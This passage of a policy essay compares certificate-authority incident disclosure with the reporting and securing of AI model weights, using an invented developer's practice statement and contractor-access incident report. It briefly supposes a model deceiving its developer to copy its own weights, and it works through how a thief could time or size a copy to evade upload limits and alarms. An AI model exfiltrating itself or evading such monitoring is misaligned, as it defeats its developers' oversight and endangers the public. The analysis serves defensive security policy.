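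But that evidence came out more than five weeks after OpenAI discovered the attack, and California's deadline is 15 days. This supports Arnold and Llerena's main objection, which is that a company may be unable to tell whether an incident meets the legal test until someone has investigated it, and reporting is meant to start that investigation. The CCADB avoids the problem by using a simpler test, whether the CA broke a rule or one of its own commitments. Even if SB 53 did apply, OpenAI's notice of 21 July contained more than the law would have required, and it was public.

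### Would a developer have to report stolen weights?

The state definition covers unauthorised access to model weights, changes to them and their removal, but only if they cause death or bodily injury. A thief who copied a model's weights and kept them on a private server would injure nobody, so the developer would have no duty to report the theft under this part of the definition.

The other parts are unlikely to help. A theft by a person does not involve deception by the model. If the model had deceived its developer to copy its own weights, the developer would probably have to report it, so the law could require a report when a model takes the files but not when a foreign intelligence service does. If someone later used the stolen copy to hurt people, the developer would have to report the incident only after discovering it, and it might never learn that the attacker had used its model.

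The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. It covered theft of weights, unauthorised access to them and critical failures of a developer's controls if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had yet been harmed. New York dropped that definition when it brought the law into line with California's.

Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report model theft even if it has harmed nobody. To limit the burden, they suggest that a developer could send a simple notice while it is still dealing with an incident and a fuller report later, and that the law should protect confidential information. The two-stage reporting is close to the CCADB's preliminary and full reports. It also addresses the best objection to early reporting, which is that it distracts the people trying to stop the thief.

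The European code classifies the removal of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, so a signatory would have five days to tell the AI Office, whether or not anyone was hurt. That report is confidential, so the public might never learn of the breach. A CA that lost a signing key would have to report the loss publicly, even if nobody had yet used the key.

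## Whether the precedent carries over from signing keys to model weights

Certificate authorities (CAs) have published their practices and failures for years while still guarding their keys. Whether AI developers could do the same for access to their model weights depends on five premises:

1. Public reporting has disciplined CAs.
2. It has not armed attackers.
3. Outsiders can check what a CA publishes.
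4. Signing keys and model weights are alike in the ways that matter.
5. Somebody can compel AI developers to be candid, as browser makers compel CAs.

The argument can still hold with a weak premise if something else can take that premise's place. For example, an auditor might be able to check a developer's claims if the public cannot.

### Has public reporting disciplined CAs?

Entrust's removal is the clearest case in which public reports had consequences. Mozilla (2024) considered the incidents behind it relatively minor at first. Entrust had misunderstood the rules for extended validation certificates. It then made matters worse by choosing to keep issuing the faulty certificates and taking too long to fix the problem. It had handled similar incidents badly in 2020 and promised to improve.

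A commenter compared seven promises that Entrust had made on Bugzilla in 2020 with the plan it submitted in June 2024. Several appeared in both. For example, Entrust had promised in 2020 to tell customers how quickly it had to revoke faulty certificates, and in 2024 it was still planning a campaign to educate them. Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, concluded that the new commitments were not meaningfully different from the ones Entrust had broken. Mozilla set its own cut-off for new Entrust certificates at 30 November 2024.

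Google gave almost the same reasons for removing Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock in 2025 as it had for Entrust, and added that both CAs had shown a "loss of integrity". Chrome would reject any of their certificates first logged after 31 July 2025. Google's announcement did not list the incidents, but readers could look them up. According to DigiTimes, a Taiwanese government CA that Chunghwa runs misconfigured more than 6,450 certificates in 2024 and missed the five-day deadline for revoking some of them. The same year, Netlock had to replace its report on a late revocation with one that answered the community's questions (nagy.nikolett, *NETLOCK*).

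In all three cases the browser makers acted on an accumulated record of poor responses. This seems typical. Unmitigated Risk's *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory*, a blog post about a public database of CA incidents, counts 16 distrust decisions. Ten followed a documented pattern of earlier incidents, and the median time from a CA's first incident to its removal was 3.2 years. The blog's author sells compliance software and so has an interest in showing that CAs are removed because of compliance failures, but the Entrust case fits the pattern well.

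The evidence that the remaining CAs improved is harder to interpret than the evidence that bad ones were removed. Serrano, Hadan and Camp, in *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, reviewed more than 1,300 bug reports and other public sources and identified 379 incidents, nearly all from 2008 to early 2019. The most common type, at 39%, was a certificate with an incorrect field, and the most common cause was a software bug. In 52 cases, or 14%, they judged that the CA had knowingly put its business ahead of the rules.

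The CAs themselves had disclosed only 67 of the 379 incidents. They disclosed 24 of the 91 caused by software bugs but 5 of the 52 caused by business decisions. At the time, CAs did not have to report every incident within 72 hours, so the rates are probably higher today. The difference between the two kinds of incident still matters for AI developers, who may also find it easier to admit that a permission check failed than that a manager waived it.

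Serrano and colleagues found that the number of incidents per year had risen steeply, and took this as a sign of chronic trouble. They also cited measurements showing that faulty certificates had become much rarer. Both can be true because Certificate Transparency and free checking tools had made errors easier to spot, so outsiders could report more of them even while CAs made fewer. So a count of incidents can't show whether CAs are getting better. In *PKI Incident Reporting Trends*, Abbott, Blasio and colleagues (2025) collected 597 Bugzilla reports of incidents up to the end of 2021, and still saw a need for systematic improvement.

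In the Observatory's larger collection of 1,690 incidents from 2014 to 2025, wrongly issued certificates make up a shrinking share. What the blog's author calls governance failures, such as missed deadlines and breaches of a CA's own policy, rose from 21% of incidents in 2019 to 60% in 2025. Part of that rise must come from new rules, because a CA can't miss a reporting deadline that doesn't exist yet.

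An AI developer could conclude from this record that reporting rules generate more reports about reporting. Wilson (2026), in *Mozilla News*, sorted 75 incidents by type, and 14 were failures to disclose. A list that Wilson (2026) posted the same month included eight CAs whose only offence was missing contact information in the CCADB. The sanction does not always stop reporting failures either. Nine months after Google's announcement, Netlock had five open incidents on that list. Three concerned its own reporting: it had missed the 72-hour and 14-day deadlines and left out the section on related incidents.

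Reports can also be shallow. Unmitigated Risk's *When Compliance Records Become the Only Honest Signal* argues that a CA can close a report more easily by blaming "human error" than by naming the broken system and committing to a specific fix. It also cites a flaw in a CA's checks on applicants that went unnoticed for seven and a half years.

The complaint that the paperwork is trivial is mostly fair, but some of it matters, since somebody who finds a stolen key needs to know whom to call. The logs and checking tools probably did more than the written reports to reduce faulty certificates. The reports gave browser makers a dated record of a CA's promises, which they could hold against it years later. An AI developer's reports would provide such a record only if readers could compare each one with the last.

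### Has publication helped attackers?

Published accounts of the best-known CA break-ins do not trace them to information in a practice statement or an incident report. DigiNotar's intruder came in through the company's web servers, and DigiCert's attacker tricked support staff with a malicious file. Serrano and colleagues counted 11 incidents in which someone hacked a CA or a company working for it, and attributed 10 to poor security controls. They added that the causes were generally predictable, known problems.

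This is weak evidence that published documents don't help attackers. Even if investigators had ruled out such help in all 11 cases, one attacker in ten might still rely on these documents, since the chance that none of the 11 did would then be 0.9^11, or about 31%. In practice investigators can rarely rule it out, because nobody knows who has downloaded a CPS and an intruder has no reason to mention having read one.

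CAs have also kept the most dangerous material private. When Wilson published a review of 141 incident reports from early 2026, Suchan Seo asked whether it covered reports about security vulnerabilities, which outsiders can't read. Wilson replied that it covered only ordinary compliance reports. Many of those concern a wrong field in a certificate or a late filing, and wouldn't help an attacker. The experience of CAs therefore supports AI developers publishing the same kinds of material, filtered in the same way. It does not show that developers could safely publish more, or that reports about access control failures would be as harmless as reports about errors in certificates.

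Publishing a failure can also put other companies at risk. In 2011 an attacker compromised several resellers of Comodo, a large CA, and obtained certificates for Google, Yahoo and Skype addresses. Comodo had trusted the resellers to check that applicants controlled their domains. It stopped relying on them for this after the attack, but other CAs, including Symantec, still let resellers do the checks, according to SSLMate, a company that monitors certificates. Anyone who read about the attack could have tried it on those CAs' resellers.

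There are few AI developers, and several rent computers from the same cloud companies, so one developer's account of a lapse could point to a weakness at another. A developer can avoid exposing the others by warning them privately and giving them time to fix the weakness before publishing. Keeping a lapse secret can also harm people, as the DigiNotar case showed. Comodo's rivals could have learned from its mistake, and according to SSLMate, Symantec's failure to do so contributed to browsers' decision in 2017 to stop trusting its certificates.

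### What can outsiders check?

A CA cannot keep its main product, certificates, secret. *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)* (Fotouhi Tehrani, Hiesgen et al., 2024) describes two ways for a domain's owner to deal with false certificates. The owner can try to prevent them by publishing which CAs may issue certificates for the domain, or find them in the public logs and have them revoked. The second method works even if the CA is lying, because the CA does not control the evidence.

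Outsiders have made good use of this. According to the Observatory, root programs found 52% of all incidents and automated outside tools found another 14%, while CAs themselves found only 9%. These shares depend on how the Observatory classified each report, but even with a large error, outsiders would have found many more incidents than CAs did.

Model weights have no public logs like those for certificates. When an engineer copies a checkpoint, the only traces are in the developer's own records and perhaps its cloud provider's. Outsiders would usually learn of a theft only if the thief published the files, as happened with LLaMA and Miqu. The comparison with CAs is weakest here, but the difference matters less because outsiders can't observe access inside a CA either. They had to take Entrust's word that nobody had misused the former administrator's permission. Outsiders therefore depend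 on auditors to check access controls at both CAs and AI developers.

An auditor of an AI developer could do several things that the public can't:

- compare the list of people who can reach the weights with the developer's published limit, on a date the developer did not choose
- ask an employee to request access without a second approver, and see whether the system refuses
- search the developer's storage for copies of the weights that are missing from its inventory
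- check the approval records for requests that broke the rules

An auditor who checks only a sample of the approval records could miss bad approvals. If 1% of approvals lacked a second person and the auditor examined a random sample of 60, the chance of finding at least one bad approval would be 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. Software could check every record, as researchers use it to check every certificate in the public logs.

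Unmitigated Risk gives several reasons to put little trust in CA auditors. The auditors are paid by the CAs they assess, they look at samples, and many are compliance specialists who focus more on whether a policy exists than on whether the system follows it. Wilson (2025), in *Mozilla News*, found a basic gap in several audit reports, which did not cover every certificate they should have.

Mozilla's remedy for those gaps was simple, because the CCADB can list all of a CA's certificates for comparison with the audit report. No outsider has a complete list of the copies of a model's weights. OpenAI itself had to shut down a second checkpoint the day after announcing that it had secured the first. An auditor would therefore have to test the developer's inventory before relying on it.

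A developer could also make its access records harder to falsify by publishing a short fingerprint of the log each day. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the log's contents, but changing an old entry would produce a different fingerprint, so an auditor could later tell whether anyone had rewritten the log. This could have exposed the tampering at DigiNotar, but it would not reveal access that the system never recorded, as when Anthropic's logging was off.

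### How alike are keys and weights?

A CA can keep a private key of a few kilobytes inside a hardware module and revoke its certificates if the key is stolen. Model weights are far larger, and a developer has to load them onto many machines and cannot recall a stolen copy.

The difference in how signing keys and model weights are stored is smaller than it looks, because either can be misused without being copied. As the title of Unmitigated Risk's *HSMs Largely Protect Keys from Theft Rather Than Abuse* suggests, a hardware module does little to stop someone from misusing a key, which was the problem at DigiNotar. Anthropic's contractors likewise used models they could not copy. A useful public account of either has to cover who can use it as well as who can copy it.

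Revocation is also less certain in practice than in theory. Unmitigated Risk's *Incident Response Done Right* contrasts two CAs. Let's Encrypt revoked 1.7 million certificates within hours in 2020 after finding a bug in its own checks. DigiCert announced that it would revoke certificates within 24 hours after an outsider found an error, then extended the period to five days, and one customer obtained a temporary court order against it. Revocation can't undo the exposure of anything a spy has already read, but it does eventually stop the damage, whereas a developer whose weights have been stolen can only wait for newer models to make them less valuable.

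Each of these differences affects the case for disclosure, often in both directions:

| Difference | Reason for more secrecy | Reason for more disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Weights are far larger than keys | A thief who knew the alarm settings could spread the copying over weeks | A firm cap on outgoing data slows a thief who knows about it |
| Weights run on many machines, often at other companies | An attacker has more sites and staff to choose from, so names and locations are more useful | More organisations share responsibility, and readers need to know which of them the controls cover |
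| Nobody can recall stolen weights | One successful use of a current weakness could do lasting harm | Outsiders have to judge the controls before a theft, because they can do little afterwards |
| A thief can run a stolen model in private | The developer may never learn that something it published helped the thief | The public is less likely to discover a theft without the developer's help |

The most important difference is that a theft of model weights is permanent, whereas browsers can still reject a CA's certificates after a break-in. Swire's model compares how much publishing information helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Permanence makes it more dangerous to publish a weakness that is still open, so an AI developer should be at least as strict as a CA about keeping it private until the repair is complete. Permanence also makes a description of the controls more valuable,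 because poor controls need to be discovered before the weights are stolen.

A developer has a commercial reason to prevent theft even without outside pressure, because it has spent a great deal on the model and would not want a competitor to have it. This differs from the situation of CAs, which Serrano and colleagues described in terms of moral hazard, where one party decides how much risk to take and another suffers the harm. But the developer's commercial interest only justifies protecting the model up to what it is worth to the business, and if a thief used the model to plan attacks, most of the harm would fall on other people. The commercial motive also weakens as a model ages. A company may care little about guarding a model it has stopped selling, even if that model is still dangerous without its safeguards.

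### Who could play the root program's part?

Browser makers are unusually well placed to discipline CAs because they can act without going to court and website operators can buy much the same product from another CA. Sectigo moved more than half a million certificates from Entrust's systems to its own (Sectigo, 2025). Taiwanese officials had advance information about Google's plans for Chunghwa and began giving government websites second certificates in March 2025, before the public announcement, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The Government had Proactively Deploys Dual Certificate Mechanism*.

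Browser makers can also adjust the sanction. They can phase out a CA that has fallen short but is not immediately dangerous by setting a cut-off date for new certificates, as SSLMate's *Entrust Distrust More Disruptive Than Intended* explains. Such a CA can try to return. Chunghwa aimed to regain Chrome's trust by March 2026, and by the end of 2025 it had asked Mozilla to accept a new root (*Add Chunghwa Telecom CHT TrustRoot CA*, filed by realsky).

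Root programs are imperfect overseers. Google and Microsoft run CAs of their own, so they set conditions for their competitors. Root programs also now join few of the discussions of incident reports. According to the Observatory, Mozilla took part in the discussion of 79% of reports in 2017 but 8% in 2025, when Chrome's team took part in 18%. Microsoft had no recorded comments on any of the 1,690 incidents. In 2025 Mozilla listed "more digging, scrutiny, and follow-up questions" among the improvements it still had to make. An overseer of AI developers would need enough staff to read the reports it required.

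No organisation has a browser maker's combination of power and independence over AI developers, but four groups have some of it.

Governments have the broadest powers: they can demand records, forbid a release and refuse to buy a product. So far they have used these powers little to make developers disclose security lapses. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to fall under the main publishing duties, whereas Entrust lost a whole line of business when browsers stopped trusting its new certificates. A government may also hesitate to weaken a company that it relies on or sees as a national champion. It could adapt the browsers' cut-off date by barring a developer from releasing its next model until it has dealt with a lapse, while letting current customers keep the models they have.

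**Large customers** can take their money elsewhere, and a bank or a ministry can insist on seeing an audit report before signing a contract. A debate about Entrust shows the limits of relying on customers. Commenters noticed that Entrust charged extra for tools that replace certificates automatically, although it had promised in 2020 to recommend automation to its customers, and one proposed that Mozilla ban such charges. Jeffrey Walton replied that the market should punish Entrust and that Mozilla should not interfere. Mike Shaver answered that a CA's first responsibility is to the web's users, not to its customers.

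Shaver's point applies even more strongly to AI developers. Their customers want good answers and care about their own data, but a stolen model might harm people who have never bought anything from the company. Any audit report a customer obtains will probably be confidential too, so the public would benefit only indirectly.

Cloud providers come closest to having the practical power over AI developers that browser makers have over certificate authorities, because a developer that lost access to their computers could not serve its customers. They also see some of the evidence directly. But they earn money from the developers, and Google and Microsoft build competing models. Worse, an honest account of weight access would have to cover the providers' own staff and buildings, so a provider that published a developer's lapse might also be publishing its own.

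Insurers could charge developers more for weak controls, and they have a financial reason to check those controls. But they would find the loss hard to price, because few thefts of weights are known and the worst harm would fall on third parties. A rich developer could also go without insurance. Insurance might encourage developers to tell an insurer about their controls, but it gives them no particular reason to tell anyone else.

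A government body is the best candidate, mainly because it can act for people who are not customers and can also demand evidence from cloud providers. Customers and insurers could add useful pressure by refusing to deal with developers that have no independent audit.

Whoever takes on the role could end up punishing only the developers that are honest about their failures. Entrust's history looks discouraging. In Serrano and colleagues' data, Entrust had disclosed six of its eight incidents itself, tied for the highest rate of any CA, while nineteen root CAs with more than three incidents each had disclosed none of theirs. Five years later, Entrust was no longer in Chrome's root store.

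Eight incidents are a small sample, however, and Google and Mozilla removed Entrust for what it did after reporting incidents, not for reporting them. The same data includes 28 incidents at WoSign and StartCom, which disclosed none of them and still lost the browsers' trust years before Entrust did.

Silence fails for CAs because outsiders are likely to find out. Suppose a company expects a penalty *R* if it reports a lapse and a larger penalty *C* if someone discovers a lapse that it hid, and let *p* be the chance of discovery. If it cares only about penalties, it will report when:

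*R* < *p* × *C*

If outsiders would discover half of all hidden lapses, the penalty for a lapse found to have been hidden has to be more than twice the penalty for one that was reported, and if they would discover one in ten, it has to be more than ten times as large. Public logs keep the chance of discovery high for faulty certificates. For lapses in access to weights, that chance depends on auditors, employees willing to speak up and whether thieves leave traces. A regulator that fined every reported lapse heavily would mostly encourage developers to hide them. It would do better to treat promptly reported lapses leniently and work to raise the chance that hidden ones are discovered.

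## A worked practice statement and incident report for weight access

Larkfield is an imaginary AI developer, and all names, dates and figures in this example are invented. It has trained a model with 500 billion weights, which fill one terabyte at two bytes each. Its staff and AI agents use the unreleased model for research at three sites, one that Larkfield runs and two that it rents. Larkfield wants to publish a practice statement on access to these weights, modelled on a CA's certification practice statement (CPS). Later it has to report a lapse. A government regulator oversees Larkfield, much as browser makers oversee CAs, and can receive information in confidence.

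### Ten entries

Larkfield first has to define its terms, because much can depend on one word, as in the dispute over Anthropic's use of "insiders". "Standing access" is a login to the storage systems that lasts until somebody removes it. "Reading" the weights means opening the files that contain them, not sending the model a question.

The table gives weak and strong wording for the entries that Larkfield can publish. All the figures are invented.

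| Entry | Weak wording | Strong wording | What Larkfield does not publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | Authorised staff may access the weights as needed. | Only storage engineers, training engineers and interpretability researchers may read the weights. | Confidential: the teams involved |
| Number of people | A small number of people have access. | Between 11 and 20 people hold standing access. No more than 60 people in total may read the weights. | Confidential: the exact number on any date |
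| Approval | Access requires appropriate approval. | A second person, from a different team, must approve every request to read the weights. Each approval expires within 12 hours. | Internal: the settings of the approval software |
| Access reviews | We review access periodically. | We review every permission at least once every 30 days, on dates that we vary. | Internal: the dates |
| Leavers | We remove access promptly. | We remove access within 24 hours after a person's employment, contract or project ends. | Internal: the step-by-step procedure |
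| Logs | We keep logs for an appropriate period. | We log every login, approval and read. We keep the logs for at least two years in a system that storage engineers cannot edit. | Internal: where the logs are |
| Third-party sites | Our partners have equivalent security. | Three sites hold the weights, and we rent two of them. The owners' staff can enter the buildings but have no accounts on our machines. An outside auditor visits every site each year. | Confidential: the addresses |
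| Outgoing data | We monitor and limit outgoing data. | Hardware limits the total data leaving the three sites. At that limit, a full copy takes at least 90 days to send, and the smallest copy we consider usable takes at least 5. An outside auditor tests the limit twice a year. | Confidential: the limit at each site and the alarm threshold |
| Hardware and network layout | None | None | Confidential: an outline of the main systems. Internal: diagrams, server names and network addresses |
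| Staff names | None | None | Internal: the full list |

Larkfield sorted the entries with the ordered disclosure test. None of them is a password or a key, so Larkfield could not immediately rule out publishing any of them. An attacker could easily learn the roles from job advertisements and the rented sites from their owners' publicity, so Larkfield publishes both. It varies the dates of its access reviews so that nobody can time a theft around them, and publishes only the longest gap it allows between reviews.

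For several entries, a less exact statement is almost as informative as an exact one. The number of people with standing access may change with every hire, but a band of 11 to 20 stays accurate for longer, and Larkfield would still have to amend the document if the number doubled. A band of 1 to 100 would be too wide to be useful. Larkfield expects to do better than its stated limits of 24 hours for removing leavers' access and two years for keeping logs, so a dismissed engineer can't count on having a full day of access left.

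Larkfield has to judge who would benefit more if it published the approval rule. It publishes the rule because the rule still works against a thief who knows it.

Readers can judge the other commitments without the layout or the names. The regulator receives an outline of the layout so that it can ask whether the controls cover every system. It does not receive the names, because the list would identify people worth bribing. The auditor reads the list at Larkfield's office and checks it against the published band.

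### Checking the entries against RAND's levels

Precise wording does not make a control strong. Larkfield could truthfully promise, in exact terms, to review access once every ten years. Readers need an outside benchmark, and *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) was an early attempt to provide one. It draws on interviews with 32 experts and describes example measures for five levels of security. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and Level 4 should stop most operations by leading state hackers.

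| Subject | Larkfield (invented) | RAND |
|---|---|---|
| People | Up to 60 may read the weights, and 11 to 20 have standing access | Level 3: up to 100 may run their own code on the weights if the output is limited, 50 may work with them on an isolated network and 20 may copy them. Nobody has persistent access |
| Approval | Two people for every read | Level 3: at least two people for changes to sensitive code. Several people, including a senior executive, for each full copy |
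| Leavers | 24 hours | Level 2: the security team "frequently" removes unneeded permissions |
| Logs | Two years, and storage engineers cannot edit them | Level 2: nobody can edit them, with no set period |
| Third parties | Two rented sites | Level 3: no outside service has access to the weights, and no other organisation shares the machines |
| Outgoing data | One megabit per second in total | Level 3: for some uses, less than 1% of the weights' size per year. Level 4: about 5% per year across all connections, limited by hardware |

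Larkfield falls short of Level 3 because some of its staff have standing access. Its rented sites might pass if nobody else uses the machines. The draft does not say whether anyone else does, but Larkfield could add that in one sentence.

The comparison also shows that Larkfield doesn't say who may make a complete copy of the weights, which is more dangerous than reading part of them, and doesn't mention background checks. RAND recommended extensive screening every six months for people with access.

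Larkfield's wording on people who leave is stricter than RAND's. Larkfield took its 24-hour limit from the network security rules for CAs, which suggests the two fields could usefully borrow from each other.

RAND described its measures as a rough guide, not a standard, and its experts disagreed about some of them. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access was cut to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Larkfield's 60 is therefore not a clear pass or failure, but publishing the number lets people argue about it. Without published facts, outsiders have to guess how secure developers are. *Security*, a talk from May 2025, estimated that most leading labs were between Level 2 and Level 3, and noted that this was not publicly stated anywhere.

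Later work has concentrated on Level 5, which should withstand the most capable states' highest-priority operations. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposed a national effort to reach it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published a preliminary draft of requirements that take years to prepare. Under the draft, the developer would keep the weights on machines that are cut off from outside networks and run only code it has tested and signed. Two people would have to authorise each operation on the weights, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group. The developer would rescreen that group every 13 months, less often than RAND had recommended for Level 3.

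*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's security levels to the techniques that developers use to build models. An employee can give away a technique in a conversation, so a limit on outgoing data does little to protect it. Larkfield should specify that its statement covers only the weights.

### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

The limit on outgoing data is the hardest entry to write, because it involves one number that Larkfield can safely publish and another that it can't. The network hardware lets out one megabit per second in total. A terabyte is eight trillion bits, so a full copy takes eight million seconds, or about 93 days. More generally, the time in days is:

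8 × *S* × *f* ÷ (86,400 × *R*)

Here *S* is the size of the weights in bytes, *f* is the fraction of those bytes the thief has to send, and *R* is the limit in bits per second.

The uncertain part is *f*. Larkfield stores each weight in 16 bits, but RAND warned that models still work fairly well with four, and that if a model consists of partly separate "experts", a portion of it, perhaps a quarter, might be dangerous by itself. RAND advised developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the stored size.

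| What the thief sends | Size | Time at one megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| The weights as stored | 1,000 gigabytes | 93 days |
| All the weights at four bits each | 250 gigabytes | 23 days |
| A quarter of the weights at four bits each | 62.5 gigabytes | 5.8 days |

A developer that published only the 93 days would mislead readers about its security. Even if the developer changes nothing, *f* can also fall. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines how compression makes theft more practical, and describes strict upload limits as one of the most straightforward and effective defences. Larkfield should recalculate its minimum times at least once a year and date the result.

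Larkfield divides its limit of one megabit per second among its three sites. If each site could send that much, a thief who had broken into all three could take a different third of the model from each. The full copy would then take 31 days, and the smallest usable copy less than two days.

Publishing the time a full copy would take also avoids confusion over units. RAND gave 400 kilobytes an hour as an example limit and described it as about 100 bits per second, but it is about 111 bytes, or 889 bits, per second. If Larkfield made the same mistake and set its limit at one megabyte per second instead of one megabit, a full copy would take less than 12 days instead of 93.

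Larkfield's limit is loose by RAND's standards. It allows 3.9 terabytes out over a year, almost four times the size of the weights and about 79 times what RAND suggested for Level 4. Larkfield's limit is this high because its staff need the model's answers. If each token, or fragment of a word, takes four bytes, the limit allows about 31,000 tokens per second. RAND's allows about 400, enough for eight people or agents receiving 50 tokens per second each. RAND reported a heated debate among its experts about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to it.

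Thiergart and colleagues would make a hardware limit mandatory but let each organisation calculate it from the size of its model and the attackers it expects. They suggest reducing the need for outgoing data, for example by deleting the model's written reasoning before its answer leaves the protected area. They acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that must leave. A company serving millions of customers from one site may not meet that condition, and it should say so instead of publishing an impressive number that covers only its research machines.

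### The number to publish and the number to withhold

Larkfield also has an alarm that sounds when more than four gigabytes of unexplained data leave in a day. If a thief doesn't know about it and sends data as fast as the hardware allows, the alarm sounds after about nine hours, when the thief has only 6% of the smallest usable copy.

If Larkfield published the threshold, the thief could send 3.9 gigabytes a day without setting off the alarm. At that rate, the smallest usable copy would take 16 days and a complete four-bit copy 64 days.

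The minimum copying time is much less useful to a thief. A thief who knows the model's size can calculate the hardware limit from this time, but can't exceed it. They also learn that they must stay hidden for at least five days, which might persuade them to bribe an employee or steal a drive instead. Larkfield should assume that a capable thief would consider those routes anyway.

A minimum time can also be misleading if it covers only the network. Larkfield would need three months to send its own model to a new site at one megabit per second, so it would instead move the weights on encrypted drives, as Thiergart and colleagues propose for large transfers. The network limit would not apply to those drives. Larkfield should therefore state, in the missing entry on complete copies, who approves such a transfer and how it accounts for every drive.

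The public has to trust the auditor on whether the limit works, but the test is simple. For an hour, the auditor sends dummy data from a machine that holds the weights. If more than 450 megabytes get out, the limit has failed. The auditor should also look for routes around the limit, as RAND recommends for Level 4, and privately check that the alarm sounds at its secret threshold. The auditor can then publicly confirm the minimum time and that the alarm passed its test.

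### A contractor's leftover access

The invented lapse concerns a contractor who maintained Larkfield's storage systems. The project ended on 3 March, but the contractor's standing access stayed active for 40 days, until 12 April. This is how Larkfield might fill in the main fields of the CCADB template, with the questions about certificates adapted to weights:

| Field | Larkfield's entry (invented) |
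|---|---|
| Title | Larkfield: Contractor's access to weight storage not removed within 24 hours |
| Dates | Failure began on 4 March, 24 hours after the project ended. Staff found it on 12 April at 10:00 UTC and ended it at 10:25. |
| Commitment broken | Practice statement, "Leavers" |
| Source | Self Reported |
| Impact | One account could log in to the storage systems for one model. Reading the weights also required a second person's approval. The logs cover all 40 days and record no login, approval or read by this account. |
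| Timeline | 3 March: project ends. 18 March: an access review leaves the permission in place. 12 April: the next review finds it. |
| Related incidents | None at Larkfield in the past two years. Entrust reported a similar failure in 2025. |
| Contributing factors | The access tool did not end the permission when the project closed. Reviewers checked that somebody had approved each permission, but not that its holder still needed it. |
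| What went well | The contractor could not have read the weights without a second person. |
| What didn't go well | The March review missed the permission. |
| Where we got lucky | Nobody stole the contractor's login details while the account was active. |
| Actions | Prevent: repair the access tool by 20 May. Detect: from 1 May, managers confirm at every review that each person still needs access. Mitigate: by 1 June, disable any account that nobody has used for 14 days. |
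| Measures of success | The auditor closes a dummy project and checks that access ends within 24 hours. Larkfield publishes the number of unneeded permissions that its reviews find each quarter. |

Larkfield has to report this lapse only because it worded its practice statement carefully. The contractor had moved to another client but still worked for the same outside company. If the statement had promised to remove access only when somebody "leaves", Larkfield could have argued that nobody had left.

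The lapse also exposes a weakness in the strong wording for access reviews. Larkfield kept its promise to review every permission within 30 days, yet an unneeded permission lasted for 40 days. The promise specified how often reviews would happen but not what reviewers would check. Larkfield should publish a new version of the statement that requires a manager to confirm, at each review, that each person still needs access.

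In the impact field, Larkfield says that the logs "record no login, approval or read", which is a narrower claim than saying that nobody read the weights. Because Larkfield states what it searched, an auditor can repeat the search.

The limit on outgoing data would not have been enough to show that the contractor didn't take the weights. Under that limit, 432 gigabytes could have left Larkfield's sites in 40 days, which is more than a complete four-bit copy of the weights. The conclusion that nobody took them therefore depends mainly on the logs.

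### Releasing the report in stages

While repairing the access tool, Larkfield's engineers discover that it failed because it treats a contractor's permission as permanent when the end date in their record is blank. Staff check every other contractor by hand on 13 April and find no more leftover access. Until the repair is finished, however, anyone who can edit a contractor's record could delete the end date and give the contractor permanent access. Larkfield should therefore keep this weakness out of public documents until 20 May.

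| Date (invented) | Audience | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April, within 24 hours of discovery | The regulator, in confidence | The systems the account could reach, the state of the log search, and how the tool might have failed |
| 15 April, within 72 hours | The public | What happened, the commitment broken, the dates, and whether the access has ended |
| 29 April, within 14 days of the first public notice | The public | The full report, with a marked gap where the blank field belongs and the date when Larkfield expects to fill it |
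| 20 May, after the repair | The public | The missing detail and the result of the auditor's test |

The notice of 15 April can be very short:

> On 12 April we found that a contractor's login to our weight storage had stayed active for 40 days after a project ended. This broke our commitment to remove access within 24 hours. We removed the login 25 minutes after discovering it. We have found no sign that anyone used it, but we are still searching the logs.

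A thief can do nothing with this notice, because the login no longer works.

Mozilla might not require a CA to send the confidential notice for a lapse like this, since it looks like a minor policy violation. But on 13 April Larkfield has not finished searching its logs, so it does not know whether anybody used the login. Because nobody can recall stolen weights, a regulator of AI developers should require notice as soon as a developer finds that someone might have had unauthorised access to them.

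This will produce many notices about harmless lapses. To keep the burden small, the regulator could accept a one-page form and let the developer close each case with a second page once the logs show no problem.

### If the logs were incomplete

Suppose instead that the storage system recorded nothing from 20 to 31 March. Larkfield could say only that its logs covered 28 of the 40 days and recorded no read on those days. If the contractor had read the weights once, on a random day, the chance that the read fell in the gap would be 30%. The chance would be higher if the contractor had caused the gap, so Larkfield would have to find out whether someone had switched off the logging.

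Larkfield would also have broken its promise to log every read. Under the CCADB guidelines, this failure would need a separate report because it has a different cause, and both reports would have to mention the missing logs. If Larkfield had already said publicly that its logs were complete, it would have to correct that statement.

The hardware limit means that at most 130 gigabytes could have left during the 12-day gap. That is too little for a complete four-bit copy but about twice the size of the smallest copy Larkfield considers usable, so Larkfield could not rule out a theft. If the gap had lasted five days, at most 54 gigabytes could have left, and Larkfield could have ruled out the theft of a usable copy over the network even without logs.

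Larkfield may have other evidence, because its network hardware counts the data leaving each site, separately from the storage logs. If the counters show that only nine gigabytes left during the gap, about a seventh of the smallest usable copy, then a theft over the network is very unlikely. Larkfield should give the regulator the exact total but publish only that it was "less than a quarter of the smallest usable copy". A thief who knew how much data normally leaves could better guess the alarm threshold.

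If the counters had failed as well, Larkfield would have to treat the weights as possibly stolen. It should immediately tell the regulator so, ask the contractor's company to preserve the contractor's devices, and compare the approval records with the building's entry logs. The first public notice should say that Larkfield cannot rule out that the weights were copied. Admitting this would be embarrassing, but it would not help a thief, who would already know whether they had the weights.

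### If other developers have the same flaw

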